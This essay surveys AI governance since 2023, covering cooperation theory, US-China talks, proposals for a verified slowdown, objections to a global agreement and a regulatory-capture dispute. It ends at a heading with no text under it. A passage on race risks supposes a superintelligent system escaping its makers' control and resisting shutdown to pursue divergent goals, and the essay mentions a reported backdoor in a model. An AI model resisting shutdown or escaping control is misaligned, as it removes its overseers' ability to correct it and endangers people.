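# Has the governance of advanced AI become more cooperative as its risks have been more widely accepted?

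## What would count as more cooperation

The governance of advanced AI is the laws, agreements, company policies and informal understandings that constrain how people build and use the most capable AI systems. Until 2023, the warning that such systems might cause a catastrophe came mostly from a small number of researchers. Since then, many governments and the heads of leading laboratories have publicly accepted it ("endorsement", for short). The open question is whether endorsement has led the companies and states competing to build advanced AI to restrain themselves together, or whether they still race despite agreeing about the danger.

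### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed threshold for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the level of a well-educated adult and proposes measuring it with psychological tests designed for people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person instead. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reviews the popular definitions and rejects most of them as inconsistent or unworkable. A treaty against "AGI" would therefore forbid different things depending on which definition it used.

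Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in most fields. Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which it would outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to spend on a single problem. The term gained a second meaning in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces the order's definition, which covers everything US law already classed as AI, including spam filters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that this invites confusion. The single word "superintelligence" keeps the researchers' meaning, but an official US text on "super intelligence" may just be about AI in general.

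A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a numerical threshold, covering companies whose models take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

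Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then build better ones still. I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion", as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. People use the newer phrase loosely, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that its widest sense would fit almost any technology in history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". "Full" recursive self-improvement refers to this stricter sense.

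Partial automation of AI research and development is well under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite Anthropic's own count in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Whether better AI and faster research keep accelerating each other depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is above 1, the extra research labor that better AI supplies more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates they cite run from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, after full automation and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about eighteen months. The data behind the estimates are thin,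 and Chan and colleagues think the gains so far fall short of the threshold. They do count lost time for coordination among the dangers, an understandable concern given that arms treaties have taken years to negotiate.

### Three questions in one

Whether governance has become more cooperative as acceptance of the risk has spread is really three questions. The first is whether cooperation rose over the same years as acceptance. A dated list of agreements, with some judgment of what each one required, mostly answers it.

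It is harder to show that wider acceptance of AI's risks led to more cooperation than to show that the two rose together. Both could have risen because of something else, such as a serious accident or a jump in what AI systems can do. Acceptance could also have had a real effect that a worsening rivalry cancelled, leaving cooperation flat.

Whether any agreement will last is a forecast, and the record since 2023 is a weak guide to it. The political scientist Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that international arrangements are easier to maintain than to create, so one can survive in conditions that would have prevented its creation. If he is right, existing AI agreements could last even when new ones are hard to reach.

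### Cooperation and its look-alikes

Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each side pursues its own interest without considering the other, and the results happen to suit both, so neither has to adjust. In cooperation, the parties' policies conflict, or might, and they change them to fit. If two AI companies each guard their models against theft for commercial reasons, they are in harmony, and a joint pledge to do so would change nothing. They would be cooperating if each delayed a lucrative release because the other had agreed to wait.

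Keohane's broad definition of cooperation includes cases where a state quietly changes its policy to suit another without any bargain, and cases where it adjusts under threat. For rivals in a race, a narrower definition is more useful, in which each changes what it does on the understanding that the others will too, in order to reduce a risk they share.

Similar rules can spread without any such understanding. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, the law firm Skadden wrote in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) that other states might copy it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had already noted that the bill resembled New York's RAISE Act in applying only to large frontier developers, and ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, reported that some states were considering parallel bills. Imitation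 is enough to explain all of this. Rival governments could also adopt matching rules without cooperating, for example if domestic politics led Washington and Beijing each to require developers to report accidents. Parallel rules may still reduce the risk. They also make a later agreement easier, since each side would already be doing much of what it had to promise.

A developer that shelves a model after its own tests go badly is showing unilateral restraint, perhaps at great sacrifice, but it would have done so whatever its competitors did. Restraint becomes cooperation when a rival also holds back and each continues because the other does. A stated wish falls short even of restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Scientific American quoted, that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, but that statement did not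 itself slow anyone's work.

A rough test in all these cases is whether one side would reconsider keeping the measure if the other dropped it. Outsiders can rarely tell until one side does drop it, so claims about tacit cooperation between AI companies deserve some suspicion.

### Five steps

Cooperation in the narrower sense comes in degrees. A five-step scale, from least to most demanding, lets readers compare agreements that otherwise have little in common.

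1. Shared statements. The parties declare a common view and promise nothing specific. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Neither gave up a missile by saying so.
2. Exchange of information. The parties tell each other things that help to avoid accidents and misreadings. The "Hot Line" agreement of June 1963 set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and left both arsenals as they were.
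3. Voluntary commitments. The parties promise particular conduct, and nothing happens to those who break the promise. The Mediterranean Plan against sea pollution came close to this in practice. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recount in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), its sponsors won general consent by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement. Pollution went up.
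4. Commitments that outsiders can check. Someone other than the party making the promise can find out whether it keeps it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. It had no schedule of penalties.
5. Binding limits with penalties. A breach carries a cost that the parties fixed in advance. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a state that wins a case may retaliate against the loser unless every member objects. Under the earlier trade regime, members had authorized retaliation once. Even this step can erode: the United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body in 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases, which lets losing states stall.

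Checks and penalties work best together, as the regulation of oil tankers shows. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to observe, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port. A ship without the right certificate could be detained, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Downs and colleagues used the case to argue against scholars who had attributed the improvement to greater transparency alone.

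### Depth

Cooperation can rank high on the scale without anyone having changed their behavior. Those same scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any punishment for breaches, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues answered with an analogy. A school-board member finds that her district's orchestras, after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, make no more mistakes than a rival district's, and she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties and seldom negotiate one they expect to break, so good compliance may mean only that the treaty was easy to keep.

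They proposed measuring the depth of cooperation, or how far an agreement "requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence". Suppose Company A tests each new AI model for six weeks before release and Company B for five, and the two sign an agreement that requires four. Both comply, but the agreement's depth is zero. Now suppose they agree to twelve weeks instead, and Company A tests for twelve but Company B for only nine. Company B is in breach, yet A's models get six more weeks of testing than they would have had without the agreement, and B's get four more. The four-week agreement has the better compliance record, but anyone worried about the models should prefer the twelve-week one.

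Several famous agreements were shallow by this measure. The first Soviet-American arms limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Its successor allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues classed even the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, as shallow, because most of the cuts came before ratification. This is fair only for the protocol's early years, since later amendments required much more.

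Deeper agreements are also harder to sustain. In Downs and colleagues' model, two states start from tariffs of 100 percent and agree on equal cuts. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. For a 5 percent cut, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to deter both from cheating. Even with the harshest threat, a permanent return to full tariffs, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions about trade and don't apply to AI, but deeper agreements should also increase the temptation to cheat wherever each side would gain by cheating on a partner that complies.

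Downs and colleagues allowed that deep cooperation can do without much enforcement if something else reduces the incentive to cheat. They credited new technology, shifting prices, political transitions and ideas with producing more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution ever had. A spreading belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic would be an idea of that kind, so it is worth asking whether it has made governance more cooperative. They also admitted that nobody knew how to spread such ideas on purpose.

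Any estimate of depth rests on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggested using either the state of affairs at signing or the trend up to that point as the baseline. The two roughly coincided for American missile launchers in 1972, but they differ widely for AI. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. A cap at today's level would have no depth relative to the state of affairs at signing, but after two years it would hold developers to a sixteenth of the computing power they would have used if the trend had continued. The trend is the better baseline for something that changes this fast. By that baseline, a promise to do more safety testing is shallow if the companies were about to do more anyway.

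### Before 2023

Cooperation before 2023 was weak and mostly concerned problems other than catastrophic risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in May 2019. A month later the G20, which includes both the United States and China, endorsed principles drawn from them. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. These texts dealt with issues such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and none of them limited what a developer could build. Among companies, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to exchange good practice. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, but its competitors did not match the offer. National policy leaned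 toward competition. In the United States, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, which became law on January 1, 2021, organized federal research with American leadership as a stated aim, and in October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Governments first jointly named catastrophic harm from the most capable AI as a danger in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

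## Four views of where cooperation on advanced AI is heading

Three years after the Bletchley Declaration, people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about where its governance is going. Some think shared alarm is already leading rivals to cooperate. Others think the talk has changed little and expect that to continue. A third group considers today's measures far too weak, but believes the United States and China could agree to slow down and could check each other's compliance. A fourth opposes a global agreement even as a goal. Few of these people attach dates to their forecasts, so each view's implications for 2027 must mostly be inferred from its premises.

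### Shared alarm is producing cooperation

The hopeful view rests on self-preservation. Two governments that compete over chips or Taiwan would both suffer from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control. Thomas Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that seeing the same threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. His precedents include cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, along with two agreements that states reached in the past two years, one on cybercrime and one on ocean conservation.

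The precedents show that hostile states can cooperate, but none required a great power to give up a technology that it expected to settle its rivalry with another. The nuclear powers that signed the non-proliferation treaty, for example, kept their weapons.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four dangers that policymakers in very different political systems now recognize: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. The rules are also becoming more alike. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese technical framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all use a training-compute threshold near California's 10^26 operations. Several governments want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. New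 York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting.

On this view, international regimes usually start with such rules. Governments seldom begin with a comprehensive treaty for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with narrow, practical measures and built on them. If two countries already define a serious AI incident roughly the same way, they can agree to tell each other about one without first settling what AI should be allowed to do.

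Some Chinese scholars expect a similar path. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments start with misuse by terrorists and criminals. They could name kinds of critical infrastructure that need protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither accepts. For accidents, she suggests emergency contact points between agencies, which might later grow into a crisis mechanism. One practical obstacle, she says, is that in both countries the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is hopeful about the long term but cautious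 about the near term. It expects phased talks on particular issues and treats chip sales as the most readily available test of each side's sincerity.

GCSP describes the new rules as "emerging independently", so most of them are parallel rules rather than cooperation in the narrow sense. Washington and Beijing also each have their own reasons for wanting to keep powerful models away from terrorists. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the talks in May 2026 as a way to do that. Fudan University notes that this moved the subject away from military competition between the two states and toward a threat they share. That made agreement easier, but it required neither side to restrain itself. The better argument for these first steps is that they create contacts, shared definitions and some trust, which harder bargains will need.

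If this view is right, 2027 should bring working contact points, regular meetings of technical experts and perhaps a first short list of forbidden cyberattacks. Within weeks of Xiao writing in early September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which supports her view. A serious cross-border accident that neither government reported through the channel would be strong evidence against her view.

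### Competition still decides what rivals do

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws a bleaker conclusion from the same events. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

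A close race would have this effect because the leader fears that any delay will lose it first place, and the follower hopes to take it. If the gap were wide, the country behind might welcome limits that held back the leader, and the country ahead could slow down without losing its lead. By some measures, the United States and China are very close. Fudan University, citing Stanford's *AI Index Report*, gives a gap of 2.7 percent, as of March 2026, between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. The United States leads by more on other measures, such as private investment in AI, which is about 23 times China's.

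American officials also talk about their lead as something to protect rather than trade in negotiations. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and called keeping that lead "of utmost importance".

Xiao is more hopeful than McGuire, but she supplies some of the best evidence for his view. In her account, distrust has grown along with agreement about AI safety. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a Chinese model proved unexpectedly good, and the United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Governments would presumably take fewer steps like these if they were adjusting their policies to one another.

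The economist Tyler Cowen offers a reason why sincere alarm about AI might not restrain companies. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to describe the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In Cowen's account, each distrusts the others with very powerful AI and sincerely believes that the world would do best if his own company won. Someone who thinks this way can accept every warning about superintelligence and treat it as a reason to move faster.

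McGuire said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed before a round of talks due in November, expected no major breakthrough from the talks but thought that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. For 2027, she and McGuire would probably both forecast more meetings, some exchange of information, and no limit on what either country builds. They differ over whether that could lead to further agreements or is the most that talks can achieve.

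One early sign would be whether the two governments do the administrative work needed to notify each other of serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report such incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would need technical staff to handle the messages. If they do all this in 2027, McGuire's claim that there is a ceiling on cooperation will look weaker, and a mutual limit on training new models would refute it.

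### The world needs a verified slowdown

Some people agree with McGuire that little has changed, and conclude that governments must attempt far more. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Eli Lifland explains the group's reasoning in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI reliably do what people intend, and the group doesn't expect that to change within a year or two, even with AI speeding up safety research. Making the risk very small would therefore take many years of slower development. A country can slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too.

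Lifland's estimates of the effects of current proposals show how large the gap is. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In the group's model, this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a major training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days in the same model, because the company's other research continues. Lifland says that the estimates are very uncertain and that the figure for Anthropic's postponement is probably a little low. But the measures would have to be many times more effective than he thinks to add up to a delay of years.

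The pause is meant to gain time and to convince China's leaders that the United States is serious. Both governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. One model for the agreement is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began warning about superintelligence long before most governments did. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, and try to slow China by other means.

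Why would two governments that distrust each other accept this? Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the best reason, which is that neither may be able to win. They describe three dangers of racing:

- A country that races may lose. At most one can come first, and it might not be the United States.
- Racing may start a war. Leaders short of time might hand more nuclear decisions to machines. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happened. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries already risk a clash.
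- The winner may lose control of what it has built. A superintelligent system with goals that differ from its makers' could harm people while pursuing them, without any hostility, and it would have good reason to keep them from switching it off.

The last danger gives both governments a reason to prefer that nobody reaches superintelligence soon, since whoever gets there first may lose control along with everyone else. If being first brought only power, each would want it. Rendall and colleagues add that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", in which case an American sprint could create the competitor that Washington fears. Their advice is more modest than Lifland's. They want the United States to improve AI safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

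The argument depends on leaders believing in a danger that has no precedent. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, so many experts were not persuaded that it was even that likely.

A pause is also a more convincing signal than another speech, because the United States gives up some of its lead. But each month of it uses up part of the margin that the fallback plan relies on. Beijing might take the pause as an invitation to negotiate or as a chance to catch up. Lifland's plan allows for both, though if Beijing used the pause to catch up, the United States would have less room to go slowly afterwards.

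If the United States adopts a pause, people who hold this view should expect China to negotiate seriously in 2027 about limits that each side could check. Otherwise, they should expect companies to automate more of their own research that year while governments discuss incident reports.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei has moved toward the AI Futures Project's view without fully adopting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. But he thinks an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then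 try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep American controls on chip exports.

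Most of his disagreement with Lifland is about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the United States might finish the research before China catches up, and an agreement with China would be useful but not essential. Chip controls would then help by lengthening the US lead. If the research takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough, and anything that makes China less willing to negotiate becomes harmful. Xiao asks governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and Fudan University treats chip policy as a test of good faith. Amodei's combination of controls and cooperation is therefore harder to carry out than either alone, although the United States and the Soviet Union did negotiate arms treaties while restricting trade in technology.

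### A global agreement is the wrong aim

The simplest argument against a global agreement is that it would surrender a national lead. In remarks that Greminger quotes with dismay, President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that America's goal "must be to dominate the future", and that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". On this premise, a mutual slowdown is a bad deal for the leading country, which would give up a probable victory and get nothing in return if the other side cheated. Trump has accepted a channel for reporting incidents, which doesn't reduce the lead, so his position is a stronger objection to limits than to talks.

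David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, takes a different view. In May 2025 he called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier", he wrote, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that caution is also good business, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge lawsuits. He thought China "very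 unlikely" to join a global agreement.

Sacks told the two companies that they could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, and that they should stop pretending antitrust law stood in the way. But US law forbids many agreements between competitors that restrict what they produce, and two companies that he calls a duopoly would be taking an obvious legal risk. Each can slow down alone, but they may well need the government's help to slow down together.

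The objection about concentrated power applies even to an agreement that works. To enforce a worldwide limit on AI, inspectors have to know where the large stocks of chips are, check what the chips are running, and be able to shut them down. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the inspectors have to watch ever smaller facilities. They also need to understand the forbidden systems, which is a reason to let them do research that nobody else may do. A body with those powers, and no competitor to check it, could come to control the most advanced AI in the world. Kant raised a similar worry in 1795, when he warned that a single world state would decay into a soulless despotism.

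Some critics make a similar complaint about concentration within one country. Fortune (2026) reported the view that Anthropic has a "maximalist" vision, in which only it and the US government decide who may use very powerful AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train such systems, said in Paris in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted companies to develop AI in the open, but he also sells chips to nearly all of them and would lose business under most limits. Cowen has no such stake, and he too prefers that the leading companies, including Meta and Google, roughly tie for first place.

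An uncontrolled race could concentrate power as well. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence might end the present system of independent states and put itself in charge. How much an agreement would add to this risk depends on its design. The proposal that GCSP supports, from an Indian research group called the Strategic Foresight Group, would cover only the four extreme risks and rejects centralized global regulation. Two countries can also inspect each other without creating a world authority, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty. The objection is much stronger against a limit that must hold everywhere for many years, which is the kind Lifland thinks necessary.

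On this fourth view, companies in 2027 are likely to be voluntarily cautious if they find it profitable, China is likely to keep refusing any real limit, and costs are likely to be heavy wherever governments impose their own rules. A verifiable offer from Beijing would undermine the claim that China won't join, but the worry about who would run the resulting system would remain.

### The charge of regulatory capture

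Sacks and others also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation so that it serves private interests over public welfare. The standard account comes from the economist George Stigler. R Street, a free-market think tank, summarizes it as small, well-organized groups lobbying legislators for laws that benefit them. The economist Bruce Yandle added the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on moral grounds, bootleggers profited from the bans, and the alliance worked whether or not the two groups ever spoke.

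Applied to AI, the argument is mostly about costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) observes that an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size. If a team of evaluators cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 50% at a startup earning $100 million. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a company's products do, and Townhall complains that Amodei's September essay did not mention it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that a burden Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The Italian newspaper says that the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person in this case. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges financial and family ties between Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit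 that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture looks different. It happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), whereas the argument over AI rules is happening in public, before voters who are wary of the industry. Cowen agrees that the standard model of capture doesn't fit. In Townhall's own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, refused every new major carrier for 40 years. That kind of capture required an established agency, a settled industry and a public that had stopped paying attention, and AI regulation in the United States has none of these so far.

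Tabarrok's reply works better as a description of 2026 than as a guarantee about later years. UA.News also reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was leaked in October, and that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. Some of the drafting was evidently done in private, and public attention then helped to correct it, roughly as one would expect from Tabarrok's argument. But an agency created under this much scrutiny could still fall under the industry's influence ten years later, when fewer people are watching.

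The proposals themselves are better evidence than guesses about motive. In November Amodei asked for federal rules that would let states go further, and said that compliance should not shield a company from claims for damages. A company seeking protection from state laws and lawsuits would ask for the opposite. Laws like California's apply only to developers of the largest models, so they exempt most startups but would cover a new company that reached the frontier. The critics have a stronger point about evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient when the company they evaluate chooses and pays them. A regulator could remove that reason by assigning the evaluators itself.

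A rule can enrich Anthropic and also prevent a disaster, just as a ban on selling alcohol could reduce drinking while enriching bootleggers, so none of this settles whether a slowdown is a good idea. The charge is a reason to examine thresholds, liability and the choice of evaluators closely. It is much less relevant to an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, neither of which needs Anthropic's profits as a motive.

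### Where the disagreements lie

Much of the dispute is about whether statements about risk lead to changes in behavior. Greminger expects a common perception of danger to change how governments behave. Cowen argues that a company's leader can sincerely believe in the danger and still race. If Greminger's logic applied to companies, the leaders who warn most loudly should make the largest concessions when their rivals also make concessions.

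Sacks and Amodei explain the companies' recent caution differently. Sacks suggests that customers and courts would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down anyway. If so, a joint promise to slow down would change almost nothing about what they do. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if he is right, that shows only that one company held back on its own.

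Hopeful writers see the few existing agreements between states as first steps, while McGuire sees them as close to the limit of cooperation. An agreement under which either government delayed something it wanted to build would support the hopeful reading. Cooperation against terrorists would be consistent with both readings, because both governments want it regardless.

Lifland's plan also works only if each side can detect cheating by the other. Otherwise, the United States would be left with his fallback of going slowly while trying to stay ahead. Amodei doubts how far anyone can verify compliance by authoritarian governments, and good evidence that such verification works would remove one of his reasons for relying mainly on American measures. Sacks's objection is about whether China would sign an agreement at all, and inspection is useless if it doesn't.

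Even a working agreement might not last. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful through tense periods, provided that both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it. A limit on development would be harder to maintain, because each new breakthrough would make withdrawing more tempting. Lifland would need the limit to last for years, while people who fear a global authority would want to be sure that governments could still end it.

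## Who has publicly endorsed the risk, and what they endorsed

Since early 2023, campaigners have wanted a halt to the most advanced AI. The positions that the people building it will publicly endorse have changed more. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed a one-sentence statement that named the danger but requested no specific action. By late 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had asked for the means to slow down, and rival chief executives had publicly agreed that progress should be slower.

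### 2023: a pause letter and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. Its signatories called on every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments to impose a moratorium if it could not start quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

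Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures in the first days, including those of Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The total eventually passed 31,000.

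The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not seek to end all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. It also quotes OpenAI's then-recent statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to "limit the rate of growth of compute" (the computing power that goes into new models), and replies that the point had come. OpenAI had thus raised the possibility of a limit before the letter appeared, and much of the disagreement was about when to impose one.

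In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, collected signatures for a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head the three laboratories, along with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and professors at Chinese universities. It notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

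In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers wrote that they wanted to make it easier to voice severe concerns and to "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that the danger called for as much effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. That was his own view. The signatories had endorsed only the one-sentence statement, which did not require laboratory heads to stop competing to develop AI.

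### 2025: prohibitions

The campaigns of autumn 2025 called for government bans. Two nonprofits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly that September. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviors of AI are too dangerous to ever permit, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers' examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and releasing hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the organizers don't ask anyone to endorse a particular red line, and they leave the definitions to later talks among scientists and diplomats.

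Leaving the list open probably helped attract a wide coalition. More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Tsinghua University scholars Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. The Chinese developer Z.ai joined as an organization, but no large American developer did. Because the examples also cover mass surveillance and the safety of children, someone could sign without thinking that AI was at all likely to cause a catastrophe.

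In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the coalition as unusually diverse. It included Hinton and Bengio, but also Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Hardin names no head of a frontier developer.

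### 2026: requests from inside the companies

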